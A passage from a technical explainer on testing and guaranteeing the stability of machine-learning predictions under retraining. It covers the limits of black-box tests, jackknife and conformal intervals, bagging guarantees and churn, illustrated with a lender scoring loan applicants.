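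This last step can still require a lot of data if there are many types of record. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which a known rule uses a sample to pick out an event and the analyst must estimate the event's probability from the same sample. The event could be that a new applicant's prediction changes when the last training record is removed. The paper describes rules for which no method works reliably, even though there are only about n² possible record types. *Data-Dependent Probability Estimation via Sample Amplification* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for d record types, about √d records are enough for a fixed average accuracy, apart from a logarithmic factor, whereas learning the whole population takes about d. But these results concern the analyst's one training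 set, while δ* averages over all the training sets that the population could produce.

Exhaustive search also soon becomes impossible. With the same six types of record and n = 1,000, there are about 8.5 trillion possible training sets, and running the algorithm on all of them at the same speed would take roughly 2,700 years. If the algorithm uses a seed, the analyst would also have to try every seed on every training set. The computation term shows that a few runs cannot replace this full search.

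### Is exhaustive search the only way?

Luo and Barber conclude that when data are limited, exhaustive search is essentially the only universally valid way to certify stability. With little data, the label and input terms stay close to 1 unless the budget is large enough to try a substantial share of the possible labels and descriptions. A test that leaves most of them untried has little more power than certifying at random.

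The theorem shows that this kind of search is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. Its data terms disappear once the budget is large enough to include every label and description in some training set, which is a far smaller budget than trying every possible training set would require. In the table with three income bands, three data points make both terms disappear, even at n = 1,000. With 1,000 labelled records and 100 full-size trainings, the theorem would allow a power of 100%, while the binomial test achieves 5.6%. Luo and Barber leave open whether better tests can close such gaps.

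For some data spaces, the true limit on power is much closer to the binomial test's power than Theorem 1 implies. If the lender with a million possible repaid amounts raises its budget to 100 full-size trainings, it can try every amount once, so the label term disappears. Suppose A′ misbehaves only when two particular amounts appear in the same training set. For both to appear at least 10% of the time, each must appear in about 32% of training sets. The lender's 10,000 labelled records then contain neither amount about 47% of the time, which limits power to about 0.05/0.47, or 11%, unless the test also tries the two amounts together. The 100 trainings can cover only 1% of the roughly 500 billion pairs, so the limit stays at about 11%, although Theorem 1 sets no limit at this budget. This argument gives no limit for small tables such as the one with three income bands, because a single training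 set can contain every pair.

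## What a weaker question or more knowledge makes testable

The limits on power apply when an analyst wants to certify (ε, δ)-stability without assuming anything about the training procedure. The analyst can instead ask a narrower question, learn more about the procedure, or find another way to achieve what stability was meant to provide. Some of these changes help a great deal, but one that sounds helpful makes almost no difference.

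### Seeing the fitted models

Suppose a vendor keeps its training code secret but lets the lender read every fitted model in full. Kim and Barber prove in their Theorem 3 that the rare-label limit is unchanged. Their theorem doesn't include the rare-input limit, but Luo and Barber's input term gives almost the same limit. For the lender with 50,000 labelled records and n = 10,000, the power to certify a perfectly stable algorithm is therefore still at most 8.5%.

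In Theorem 4, the analyst also knows what kind of model the algorithm returns, and the test only has to be valid for algorithms that return that kind. The limit is still the same if the class of models meets one condition. For any finite collection of models in the class, any margin, and any bounded range of inputs, the class must contain another model whose predictions exceed all of theirs by at least that margin throughout that range. Linear models meet this condition because the intercept can be raised as far as needed.

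The limit applies even if the algorithm always returns a constant model, which predicts the same number for every applicant. One prediction then reveals the whole fitted model. But the unstable algorithm A′ from the rare-label proof can also return constant models, with a number that jumps when the label y\* is in the training set. The analyst understands each fitted model perfectly but still doesn't know which number the algorithm would return for a dataset nobody has tried, because each fitted model shows the algorithm's result for only one dataset.

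Knowledge about the models helps if it rules out large changes in their predictions. If the lender knew that the constant always fell between 0.40 and 0.42, it would know without any test that the algorithm is stable at ε = 0.02.

### Asking only about the seed

A lender that has settled on its training data may only want to know whether another seed would have changed its predictions. It can then use the binomial test without a second dataset. Kim and Barber do not describe this version, but it follows from their argument:

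1. Draw two independent seeds and train on the same full dataset with each.
2. Draw an applicant who was not in the training data and compare the two predictions.
3. Repeat with new seeds and a new applicant, and count the pairs of runs that differ by more than ε.

Once the dataset is fixed, the pairs are independent and each differs with the same probability, the seed instability rate. The number of pairs that differ therefore follows a binomial distribution for every algorithm and dataset. To certify a rate of at most 10% with α = 0.05, the lender needs 29 pairs that all agree, which takes 58 training runs and 29 unlabelled applications. A lender that trains on all its labelled records can run this test, although it has almost no power to certify (ε, δ)-stability.

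The remaining limit is computation, and the argument about hidden bad seeds shows that no better test could use much less of it. If a random 5.3% of seeds shift every prediction by more than ε, two runs disagree just over 10% of the time, but k runs miss all the bad seeds with probability about 0.947^k, which stays above 5% until k reaches 56. A valid test therefore needs at least 56 runs to be sure of certifying an algorithm that ignores its seed, and the test with pairs uses 58.

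#### Many applicants and one pair of models

Comparing one pair of models on 10,000 applicants measures that pair's disagreement to within about one percentage point. Like extra test points within one batch, the extra applicants give no information about other pairs. If the network that collapses in 6% of its runs makes the same predictions in all its other runs, a lender with one pair would most likely see no disagreement and report a rate near zero, with a very small and misleading margin of error.

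Extra applicants are more useful when there are also many pairs. Suppose every pair of runs disagrees on 4% of applicants. With 56 pairs and one applicant per pair, the algorithm passes the binomial test only about half the time. If the lender instead scores enough applicants to know each pair's disagreement rate almost exactly, and certifies the algorithm when all 56 rates are at most 5%, it passes essentially every time.

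The second rule is still valid if the lender chooses the 5% cut-off in advance. If the average rate is above 10%, more than 5.26% of pairs must have rates above 5%, even if those pairs disagree on every applicant. The chance that a sample of 56 independent pairs includes none of them is therefore less than 5%.

Either kind of certificate covers only one dataset. If the lender adds next month's records, the seed instability rate may change, and the old certificate does not cover the new rate.

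### What a jackknife interval needs

Kim and Barber suggest a narrower question that still concerns changes in the data. It comes from the jackknife, which is one of the main reasons to want a stability certificate at full size.

Suppose a lender has data on 99 past borrowers and wants an interval that contains the share of a loan a new applicant will repay 90% of the time. It trains 99 models, each without a different borrower, and records how far each model's prediction for the left-out borrower is from the share that borrower repaid. It then trains a model on all 99 borrowers and predicts the applicant's share. The interval extends above and below this prediction by the 90th smallest of the recorded errors.

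This can fail completely if the algorithm is unstable. Lei's averaging algorithm, for example, adds 1 to its prediction when it trains on an odd number of records. If every repaid share lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the 99 models each train on 98 records and miss by at most 0.2. The full model trains on 99 records and predicts at least 1.4, so the whole interval is at or above 1.2 and misses every applicant.

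#### The differences that matter

To see where stability is needed, we can suppose that the lender already knew the applicant's outcome and so had 100 complete records. It could leave out each record in turn, train on the other 99, and compute the miss on the one left out. The applicant's miss would be equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it would be among the 90 smallest at least 90% of the time.

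The lender can't compute the other 99 of these misses, because they come from models trained on the applicant's outcome, so the jackknife uses models trained without the applicant. The proof of coverage therefore requires the prediction for each left-out borrower to stay nearly the same when the applicant joins the other 98 in the training set. This is the change that (ε, δ)-stability limits at n = 99.

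If the algorithm is (ε, δ)-stable, an interval widened by ε at each end covers the truth with probability at least 90% − 2√δ. This is because, except with probability √δ, at most a share √δ of the borrowers have differences above ε, and those borrowers can reduce coverage by at most another √δ. With δ = 1%, the guarantee is only 70%. Raising it to 88% requires δ = 0.01%, which the binomial test could certify only after almost 30,000 clean batches.

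#### When only the applicant is random

A lender computing a jackknife interval already has the records of its 99 borrowers, so only the applicant's record is still random. Kim and Barber therefore propose data-conditional stability, which requires that adding one random record to the dataset in hand rarely moves the predictions for left-out borrowers by more than ε. They say this property appears weaker than (ε, δ)-stability and may be easier to test, but they leave the question open, and no later paper appears to have settled it.

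If the lender can hold back a few labelled records, it can use the binomial argument to test stability on its own dataset, though not across datasets. In each trial, the lender leaves out a random borrower, trains once on the remaining records and once on those records plus a held-back one, and compares the two predictions for the left-out borrower. The trials are independent given the main dataset. With n = 10,000, the lender can certify δ = 0.1 with 29 held-back records and 58 training runs, whereas it would need 290,000 records to certify stability across datasets.

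The held-back records are probably essential when the data are real-valued. Suppose the population is a huge but finite list of records unknown to the analyst, and an algorithm behaves abnormally on a random 10.1% of the training sets that consist of n different records from this list. The analyst can build only one such set, the dataset itself, because bootstrap samples of size n repeat records and invented records will not be on the list. The algorithm behaves normally on that set about 90% of the time, so the reasoning in the rare-label proof limits power to about 5.6%. This argument is a sketch, not a published theorem, but it suggests that conditioning on the data helps little without at least a few fresh labelled records.

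### Intervals that do not need stability

A lender that only wants a margin of error can avoid the stability question by using a different interval, the jackknife+, which Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani introduced in 2021. It uses the same 99 leave-one-out models as the jackknife but drops the model trained on all 99 records. Each model predicts the applicant's outcome, and the lender adds and subtracts the size of that model's error on the borrower it left out. The interval runs from the 10th smallest of the 99 lower ends to the 90th smallest of the upper ends. With Lei's averaging algorithm, the extra 1 never appears because all 99 models train on 98 records.

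A tournament argument shows why the guarantee falls from 90% to 80%. Let the 99 borrowers and the applicant be 100 players. Each pair plays a game using the model trained on the other 98, and the player with the larger prediction error wins. The interval can fail only if the applicant wins at least 90 of 99 games. Suppose s players win at least 90 games each. They play s(s − 1)/2 games among themselves, and in each game at least one of them fails to win. Each of them fails to win at most nine games, so s(s − 1)/2 ≤ 9s, which gives s ≤ 19. The applicant is equally likely to be any of the 100 players, so the interval fails at most 19% of the time. For general n, the guarantee is 80%.

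Split conformal prediction keeps the 90% guarantee and needs only one training run. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes the method, a lender with 10,000 records trains on 5,000 of them and computes the model's misses on the other 5,000. The interval for a new applicant extends above and below the prediction by the 4,501st smallest of these misses. Because the model wasn't trained on the second half of the data, the new applicant's miss is equally likely to have any rank among those misses, whatever the algorithm does. But the model learns from only half the data, which usually makes its predictions worse and the intervals wider.

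| Method, aiming for 90% | Training runs | Guaranteed coverage | Needs stability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackknife, widened by ε | n + 1 | 90% − 2√δ | Yes |
| Jackknife+ | n | 80% | No |
| Split conformal | 1, on half the data | 90% | No |

These guarantees average over training sets as well as applicants. A lender may care more about coverage for the one training set it has, where stability matters again. *Uncertainty quantification via cross-validation and its variants under algorithmic stability* (2023) points to unstable algorithms for which neither the jackknife nor the jackknife+ reaches its target once the training data are fixed. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) proves a guarantee for fixed training data for a slightly widened jackknife+, but only with algorithms that stay stable when many records change.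 Split conformal prediction doesn't need stability here either, but it needs a large sample.

None of these intervals shows whether predictions would stay stable under retraining. An algorithm that predicts a number set by the random seed still gets a valid split conformal interval, though a wide one. A lender worried about applicants' scores changing from one update to the next therefore needs a stable algorithm, even if its intervals are valid.

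### Deriving a bound from the algorithm

If the lender knows the algorithm, it may be able to calculate how far one record can move a prediction. *Leave-One-Out Stable Conformal Prediction* (Lee and Zhang, 2025) uses such calculations to speed up full conformal prediction, which retrains the model for every candidate answer for every new applicant. Lee and Zhang instead train one model on the existing data and widen its intervals by a bound on how much adding the applicant's record could change the prediction. This keeps the 90% guarantee without setting any data aside.

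Their bound for stochastic gradient descent shows how these proofs work. It compares two runs that visit the shared records in the same order, where one run also has an extra record. In each pass through the data, the extra record adds one step, which moves the weights by at most ηρ, where η is the learning rate and ρ is the largest gradient the record can produce. If the loss is convex and η is small enough, the shared steps never move the two runs' weights further apart. After R passes the weights therefore differ by at most Rηρ, and a prediction differs by at most Rηρν, where ν is the most a prediction can change per unit change in the weights.

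With ρ = ν = 1, ten passes at a learning rate of 0.001 give a bound of 0.01. This bound doesn't shrink as n grows unless the lender also lowers the learning rate or makes fewer passes. Lee and Zhang's bound, for methods that minimise a convex loss plus a penalty of strength λ, does shrink as n grows. If the corresponding constants are all 1, it is 4/(λ(n + 1)), or about 0.004 for λ = 0.1 and n = 10,000. When a bound is below ε for every possible record and applicant, the instability rate is zero, so no test is needed.

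Neural network losses are not convex. Lee and Zhang also derive a bound without convexity, but the shared steps can then push the two runs apart. If each step can widen the gap by 0.1%, then in the worst case the gap could grow by a factor of more than 10⁴³ over 100,000 steps. Real training runs rarely diverge that much, but a bound has to allow for it unless someone can show it doesn't happen.

### Certifying an actual training run

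A program can sometimes find a much tighter bound by following the team's actual training run. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) does this with a method called Abstract Gradient Training. At every training step, the program keeps a lower and an upper limit for each weight. These limits are guaranteed to hold whichever k training records are replaced, and whatever replaces them. The program then passes a new example through the network with these ranges in place of weights, which gives a range for the loss.

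The calculation holds the seed and the original dataset fixed. Unlike any black-box test, it covers replacement records that nobody has seen, including one with the rare label y\*, because the program works through the training steps. If the code contained a special rule for y\*, a sound calculation would have to include its effect.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker use these ranges to bound the gap between a model's error on new data and its error on training data. To get from one dataset to the whole population, they also bound the effect of changing many records, up to all n. Finally, they multiply the resulting bound by a correction factor, which is about 3.9 at any sample size with their default setting and 95% confidence.

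Their certificates concern the loss, but the ranges for the weights would also give a range for an applicant's score. If that range is narrower than ε, no single replacement can move the score by more than ε. The certificates cover replacement but not removal, so an algorithm like Lei's could have an excellent certificate and still not be (ε, δ)-stable.

The networks in these experiments are small. In one experiment, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker trained a classifier to recognise hate speech from the outputs of existing language models such as Gemma and Llama, which they left unchanged. The classifier had one hidden layer of 16 units and was trained on 500 examples. Computing the bounds for a setup of this size took about two seconds.

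The bounds became looser with more layers and more training steps, because the program must allow for every combination of values within its ranges, including combinations that training could never produce. A wide range may result only from these impossible combinations, so it is not evidence of instability.

### Pipelines that are only partly known

Most real pipelines mix parts that a team can analyse with parts that it can't. The language-model experiment suggests a case where analysing one part is enough. If the lender downloads a finished large language model and trains only a small final part on its borrowers' data, removing a borrower cannot affect the downloaded model. Nobody can prove much about how the large model's own training responds to a missing document, but the model is a fixed function when only the lender's data changes, so a bound on the final part covers the whole pipeline.

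This reasoning fails if an earlier step also learns from the lender's records. In another experiment, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker first reduced images of digits to 50 principal components, the combinations of pixels that vary most. If a pipeline calculates such components from its training data, replacing one record can slightly change the inputs for all the others. A certificate that treats those inputs as fixed would not account for these changes. Automatic tuning, removing outliers and rescaling by the largest value in the data cause the same problem.

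An unreadable step is harmless here if it processes each record separately. Suppose a vendor's cleaning tool converts raw applications into numbers. If the result for each applicant depends on that application alone, then replacing one raw record replaces at most one cleaned record, and the bound for the final part still holds. The lender can ensure this without trusting the vendor by running the tool afresh on each record, with no memory of earlier records and no access to others.

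If the tool must see all the records together, the lender can again test that step only as a black box. The tool alone could contain all of A′, for example by corrupting every record whenever y\* appears among them. A proof about the final part would then establish little about the pipeline.

### Assuming a shape for the noise

A team can also make assumptions about how results vary between retrainings. *The Attribution Impossibility* does this to derive its (σ/Δ)² rule for feature rankings, where Δ is the average gap in importance between two features and σ is the spread of that gap across seeds.

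In the proof, each retraining gives one number, the observed gap between the two features. The proof bounds how many retrainings an analyst needs to tell an average gap of zero from an average gap of Δ while being wrong at most a third of the time. It assumes that the gaps follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ in both cases. Under these assumptions the arithmetic is sound and gives a minimum of about 0.44(σ/Δ)² retrainings, a stronger bound than the theorem's 0.125(σ/Δ)². The paper also shows that a standard test needs about 5.7(σ/Δ)². If Δ is a tenth of σ, an analyst therefore needs at least 45 retrainings, and about 570 are enough.

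The paper goes further and claims that no algorithm can do better, even with information about gradients or the curvature of the loss. The proof doesn't support this, because it assumes an analyst who sees only the gaps. The authors checked their results with the proof assistant Lean, but for this theorem they entered two facts from statistical theory as axioms, so Lean did not verify them. The theorem is best read as applying only to analysts who retrain, record one normally distributed number each time and look at nothing else.

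The same kind of assumption would let the lender test predictions with far fewer runs. If the lender assumes that the difference between two runs' predictions for a random applicant is normal with mean zero, it only has to estimate the spread. The size of each difference then provides information, whereas the binomial test uses only whether the difference exceeds ε. If the true spread is ε/5, five pairs of runs give this test 94% power to certify a seed instability rate below 10%, compared with 8.5% for the binomial test.

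This gain depends entirely on the assumption. For the network that collapses in 6% of its runs, five pairs show no sign of a collapse 55% of the time. If the other runs barely differ, the lender would certify an unstable algorithm 55% of the time while believing it did so at most 5% of the time.

Checking the distribution's shape first helps only a little. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports that in 50 boosted-tree models trained on breast-cancer data, a standard test found no clear departure from normality for 412 of 435 pairs of features. The paper also warns that the normal formula fails for the lasso, a linear method that drops some features, and may fail for deep networks. Even a clean result from 50 models can miss rare failures, because a problem that affects 1% of seeds has about a 60% chance of appearing in none of them.

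## Making an algorithm stable by averaging over many training runs

A team that cannot certify that its training pipeline is stable can build a more stable one around it. The team runs the original pipeline, called the base algorithm, many times on random parts of the data and averages the resulting models' predictions. A theorem guarantees that the averaged algorithm is stable, so the team doesn't have to test it. The limits on testing don't rule out this guarantee, because they apply to an analyst who knows none of the code. Here the team wrote the averaging step, though the base algorithm can remain a black box.

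### Bagging

Leo Breiman proposed this method in 1996 under the name bagging. Random forests, which average many decision trees, rely on it. A simple version called subbagging works as follows:

1. Choose a subset size m, smaller than n.
2. Draw m of the n records at random, without repeats, and draw a seed.
3. Train the base algorithm on these m records with that seed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B fitted models.
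5. Score a new applicant by averaging the B predictions.

The lender might train 500 models this way, each on 5,000 of its 10,000 records.

Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, proved a guarantee for any base algorithm whose predictions lie between 0 and 1. Let p = m/n, and suppose for now that the average covers all possible subsets and seeds. For any training set and any new point, the share of records whose removal moves the prediction by more than ε is at most δ, provided that

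δε² ≥ 1/(4(n − 1)) · p/(1 − p).

For n = 10,000 and half-size subsets, at most 10% of removals can move an applicant's score by more than 0.016, and at most 6.3% can move it by more than 0.02. With subsets of 4,444 records, the limit for moves of more than 0.02 falls to 5%. The binomial test would need at least 59 batches, or 590,000 labelled records, to certify the same 5% for an unmodified algorithm.

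Smaller subsets give stronger guarantees. The table assumes n = 10,000.

| Records per subset (m) | ε guaranteed at δ = 0.1 | Largest possible effect of one removal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0016 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.016 | 0.5 |
| 9,000 | 0.047 | 0.9 |
| 9,900 | 0.16 | 0.99 |

The last column equals p, and a base algorithm that memorises its data can reach that value. Suppose the algorithm predicts 1 for anyone in its training set and 0 for everyone else. If each subset contains half the data, a past borrower appears in half of the subsets and gets an average score of 0.5. That score falls to 0 when the lender deletes the borrower's record. Bagging therefore gives a weak guarantee against the most damaging removal and a much stronger one against a random removal.

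### Why few records can matter at once

The proof concerns one training set and one applicant. Training on each subset gives a prediction, and the bagged score is the average of these predictions. After the lender removes a record, the score is the average over the subsets that don't contain it. A record therefore matters only if subsets with it tend to give different predictions from subsets without it. This can be true of only a few records at once, because the predictions lie between 0 and 1 and each record enters a subset almost independently of the others.

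To make this precise, suppose that removing any one of K particular records lowers the score by more than ε. Count how many of the K records each subset leaves out. This count has a standard deviation of about √(Kp(1 − p)), and the predictions have one of at most 1/2. The K movements add up to the size of the covariance between the count and the prediction, divided by 1 − p. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

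Kε ≤ ½√(Kp(1 − p)) / (1 − p), which gives K ≤ p/(4ε²(1 − p)).

The full proof also handles records that push the score in opposite directions. With p = 1/2 and ε = 0.02, at most 625 records can matter this much, whether the training set has 10,000 or 10 million records.

Suppose the unstable algorithm from the rare-label proof predicts 1 when its 5,000 training records include the label y\* and 0 otherwise. If one of the lender's 10,000 records has this label, half the subsets contain it, so the bagged score is 0.5. Removing any other record raises the share of subsets containing y\* from 5,000/10,000 to 5,000/9,999, which moves the score by only 0.00005. Only removing the y\* record changes the score much. Bagging has made the algorithm stable, although a score of 0.5 is still badly wrong.

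The guarantee is close to the best possible. Soloff and colleagues construct a base algorithm that predicts 1 when a subset contains more than a proportional share of a certain group of records. With n = 10,000, half-size subsets and δ = 0.1, its bagged version is not stable for any ε below about 0.012, so no theorem covering every base algorithm could improve much on 0.016.

### From one training set to the whole population

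Soloff and colleagues' guarantee averages over the choice of removed record and the seed, and it holds for every training set and every new point. It therefore also holds when averaged over training sets and new points, as in the definition of (ε, δ)-stability. If the records are independent draws from one distribution, removing the last one is equivalent to removing one at random, so the bagged algorithm is (ε, δ)-stable with the same ε and δ.

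The guarantee is stronger than the definition requires, because it holds even if the economy changes while the lender collects its data or an applicant is unlike anyone in the training set.

The theorem compares subsets of m records drawn from n with subsets of the same size drawn from n − 1, so m must stay fixed when a record is removed. If a pipeline instead sets m to half the number of records, rounded down, removing one of 10,000 records changes m from 5,000 to 4,999. Lei's averaging algorithm adds 1 when the number of records is odd, so its prediction would still jump by 1. Fixing m at 5,000 removes the jump.

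### How many training runs it takes

Nobody can average over all possible subsets, so a team averages over B random ones, and the random choice adds some variation to the predictions. Soloff and colleagues account for this by adding √((2/B) ln(4/δ′)) to ε and δ′ to δ, where the team can choose any positive δ′. With 500 subsets and δ′ = 0.05, the addition to ε is 0.13, far larger than a tolerance of 0.02. Guaranteeing even ε = 0.032 and δ = 0.2 with half-size subsets takes about 29,500 training runs. Soloff and colleagues concede that matching the ideal guarantee requires the number of runs to grow in proportion to n, and that this is typically unrealistic.

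The extra movement is often much smaller in practice, because the formula allows for subsets that disagree as much as possible. If half-size models give an applicant scores with a standard deviation of 0.05, two independent averages of 500 models typically differ by only about 0.003. A small spread also improves the ideal guarantee. Soloff and colleagues prove a version in which ε is multiplied by twice this standard deviation, which reduces the tolerance from 0.016 to 0.0016 for that applicant and training set. The lender can estimate the spread from the models it has already trained.

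The allowance for a finite B holds even if the two runs draw unrelated subsets, so it also limits how much a new seed can change the score. For the network that collapses in 6% of its runs, each average of 500 runs contains about 30 collapsed ones, so the applicant's score no longer depends on whether a particular run collapsed. But the collapsed runs pull every score slightly towards their constant prediction.

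Soloff and colleagues checked the theory in simulations that averaged models trained on 10,000 subsets, each half the size of the full training set. Logistic regression with 200 input features was very unstable when trained on 500 records, and subbagging made it stable enough to meet the guarantee. With 1,000 records, logistic regression was already stable. The subbagged version was about as stable, even though each of its models was trained on only 500 records and was very unstable alone.

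### Other averages and other changes

Barber and Samworth extend the theory to any method that averages a base algorithm's output over random versions of its data, and to any random change in the data. They prove that the mean squared change in the averaged prediction is at most a quarter of an operator norm. This norm depends on the averaging method and the kind of change made to the data, but not on the base algorithm.

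The norm is defined using functions that assign a number between −1 and 1 to each possible dataset. For each function, we average its values over the random versions of the original data, do the same for the changed data, square the difference, and average this square over the possible changes. The norm is the largest result for any such function. If a base algorithm's predictions lie between 0 and 1, they have half the range of these functions. This halves the differences and divides their squares by four, which gives the factor of a quarter.

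The smallest deletion example has two records, a and b, and subsets of one record each. The average is halfway between the function's values at a and b, and after a deletion it is one of those two values. The difference is at most 1, so the norm is 1 and the bound is 1/4. A base algorithm that predicts 1 from a and 0 from b reaches this bound. Its averaged prediction starts at 0.5 and moves by 0.5 whichever record is deleted, which is a squared change of 1/4.

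For subbagging in general, the norm is at most p/((n − 1)(1 − p)), which gives the same guarantee as Soloff and colleagues. With the lender's 10,000 records and half-size subsets, the root mean square movement is at most 0.005. Barber and Samworth also allow some records to appear in more subsets than others. If each record enters independently, the record that appears most often determines their bound. One record that appears in 99% of subsets would raise the lender's bound from 0.005 to about 0.05.

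#### Why privacy gives a weaker bound

For large n, a stability bound based on privacy is much weaker than Barber and Samworth's own bound. The privacy argument is that if removing a record barely changes the distribution of the random subsets, the average over them cannot change much either. Barber and Samworth measure the change in distribution by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A given record appears in a subset with probability p before its removal and never afterwards, so the distance is p. This limits the mean squared movement of the average to p². For half-size subsets, the root mean square limit is therefore 0.5 however large n is, while their own bound gives 0.005 at n = 10,000.

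The privacy argument is much weaker because it treats each removal separately and allows a different worst-case algorithm for each one. The operator norm argument uses the fact that the base algorithm is the same for every removal, and no algorithm can be highly sensitive to most removals once its predictions are averaged.

The right way to average depends on what changes in the training data. Ma and Sun (2026), in *Feature Bagging Provides Stability*, study the removal of an input feature, such as the borrower's employer, instead of a record. They prove that averaging models trained on random subsets of the features keeps predictions stable under this change, and that a number of models proportional to the number of features is enough to come close to the ideal average.

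### Adding noise to the data

Another option is to add random noise to the training data, train on many noisy copies and average the predictions. Barber and Samworth prove a bound for this method when corrupted values replace randomly chosen data values. For example, if one of 10,000 numbers between −1 and 1 is corrupted and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 2, the root mean square movement is at most about 0.007. But noise that strong hides most of the information each number carries about the population. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.5 raises the bound on the mean squared movement above 200, which is useless because that movement cannot exceed 1.

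Wang and Wang (2026), in *Stabilizing black-box algorithms through task-oriented randomization*, propose adding noise to keep predictions stable when a record is removed. For predictions between 0 and 1, they guarantee stability when δ times the tolerance is at least 1. Since δ is a probability, the tolerance must then be at least 1. Two numbers between 0 and 1 never differ by more than 1, so every algorithm meets this standard without any noise. Their guarantee for other output ranges is trivial for the same reason.

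Wang and Wang also prove a more general condition, in which the root mean square movement of the averaged algorithm replaces the 1. This condition is useful only to someone who already knows that the movement is small, which is what the team wanted to establish.

No better guarantee is possible for every base algorithm if the noise changes only the values in the records. For example, suppose an algorithm predicts 1 from an even number of records and 0 from an odd number. This noise leaves the number of records unchanged, so removing any record still changes the averaged prediction by 1. Subbagging avoids this by keeping the subset size fixed. Wang and Wang count subsampling as a special kind of noise, and the guarantee of Soloff and colleagues applies in that case.

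Noise may still help particular algorithms. In Wang and Wang's simulations, a neural network averaged over 1,000 noisy copies was more stable than a single network until the noise reached a standard deviation of about 2.7. But stability fell as the noise increased, so the benefit probably came from the averaging rather than the noise.

### What averaging does to the model

Bagging produces a different algorithm, which may predict less accurately. For example, the pipeline that switches from ridge regression to a neural network at 10,000 records would never use the network if the lender subbagged it at n = 10,000. Every subset would have fewer than 10,000 records, so the result would be an average of ridge regressions. Barber and Samworth leave open how much different averaging methods change the base algorithm's predictions. A team can at least compare the two versions' accuracy on held-out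 data, which is far easier than testing stability.

Averaging can also make a stable algorithm less stable. Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026), in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, tested subbagging on classifiers that assign a cause of death from interviews with relatives. They trained on 6,115 deaths and used 500 half-size subsets. For a decision tree, removing one record changed 0.2% of the predicted causes without subbagging and 1.3% with it, because the random choice of subsets added noise to an algorithm that was already almost stable. When they instead replaced the whole training set with a bootstrap sample, subbagging reduced the share of changed predictions from 31.7% to 12.5%.

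The loss of training data may be avoidable. Edelhertz and colleagues found that, for a neural network, subsets containing 95% of the records worked about as well as subsets containing half. The theorem's guarantee is much weaker at 95%, with ε rising from 0.016 to 0.069 for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.1. They also tried averaging a Rashomon set, which consists of all the models of one type that fit the full data almost as well as the best one. When they removed groups of records from home-loan data, this method and subbagging each cut the share of changed predictions from 4.1% to 0.5%. Averaging a Rashomon set requires a type of model whose near-best versions a computer can list, such as small decision trees.

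#### How much accuracy stability must cost

In *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation*, Chakraborty, Luo and Barber (2026) ask how accurate an algorithm can be if it must also meet a given standard of stability. For some problems, accuracy declines gradually as the standard becomes stricter. For others, there is a sharp threshold. A standard looser than the threshold barely reduces accuracy, but under one much stricter than the threshold, no algorithm can be much more accurate than one that always returns the same answer.

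A threshold arises, for example, when estimating the average of n numbers between 0 and 1. Replacing one number moves the ordinary average by at most 1/n. Suppose we require an estimate that moves by at most half as much, 1/(2n). Turning a dataset of all zeros into one of all ones takes n replacements, so the estimate can rise by at most 0.5, while the true average rises by 1. The estimate is therefore wrong by at least 0.25 on at least one of the two datasets, however large n is.

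The loss of accuracy also depends on whether the stability standard limits the effect of the worst replacement or only the average one. Chakraborty and colleagues find that the two standards are about equally demanding for numbers with a fixed range. When extreme values are possible, limiting only the average effect sacrifices less accuracy, because it still allows a few records to have a large influence. Bagging provides this average-case stability.

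### Labels near a threshold

A stable score can still produce an unstable decision if it is close to the lender's threshold. Soloff, Barber and Willett address this in *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax* (2024). A classifier normally returns the label with the highest score. The inflated argmax returns every label that could be the clear winner after a small change in the scores, so it sometimes returns more than one.

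With two labels and a margin setting of 0.1, the rule returns only "approve" for scores of about 0.535 or more, only "refuse" for scores of about 0.465 or less, and both labels in between. An applicant can go from a clear approval to a clear refusal only if the score moves by at least 0.07. With half-size subsets and the ideal average, at most 50 of the lender's 10,000 records could move the score that far. A loan officer could decide the cases that get both labels.

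The method depends on bagging to keep the scores themselves stable. Edelhertz and colleagues found that the inflated argmax often performed poorly on its own, while combining it with bagging most consistently brought instability close to zero. But their main measure treats "approve" and "both" as fully consistent answers. Under a stricter measure that counts a switch between them as half a change, the improvement was much smaller. The edges of the middle band are also thresholds, so an applicant who scores 0.536 can still lose a clear approval after a very small change in score.

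## How much predictions change when real models are retrained

Stability theorems limit how much predictions can change under retraining, and researchers have also measured the change by retraining many real models. Most of these experiments change only the random seed, since that requires no new data. Their results are averages for particular pipelines, not guarantees, and how well they support a claim about further runs depends on the number of independent runs measured.

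### Churn and accuracy

Companies replace their models regularly, and each new version changes some predictions without improving them. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) defines the churn between two models as the share of test cases on which their predictions differ.

Two models can be equally accurate and still have high churn. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the example of two models that are each 60% accurate but agree on 20% of cases. Suppose two models make yes-or-no decisions about ten applicants. The first is right about applicants 1 to 6, and the second is right about applicants 5 to 10. They agree only about applicants 5 and 6, so churn is 80%. If both had been right about the same six applicants, churn would be zero.

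For yes-or-no decisions, churn is at least the difference between the two models' accuracies and at most the sum of their error rates. Replacing a model that is 90% accurate with one that is 91% accurate can therefore produce churn of anywhere from 1% to 19%. This example comes from Cormier and colleagues, and *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) also uses it. At 1% churn, every changed prediction is an improvement, and engineers need to label only ten changed cases to confirm that the new model is better. At 19%, just over half the changes are improvements, and engineers need almost 1,000 labels.

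For a classifier that outputs 0 or 1, the instability rate δ* is the average churn between a model and a version retrained with the same seed but without one record. The seed instability rate is the average churn when only the seed changes.

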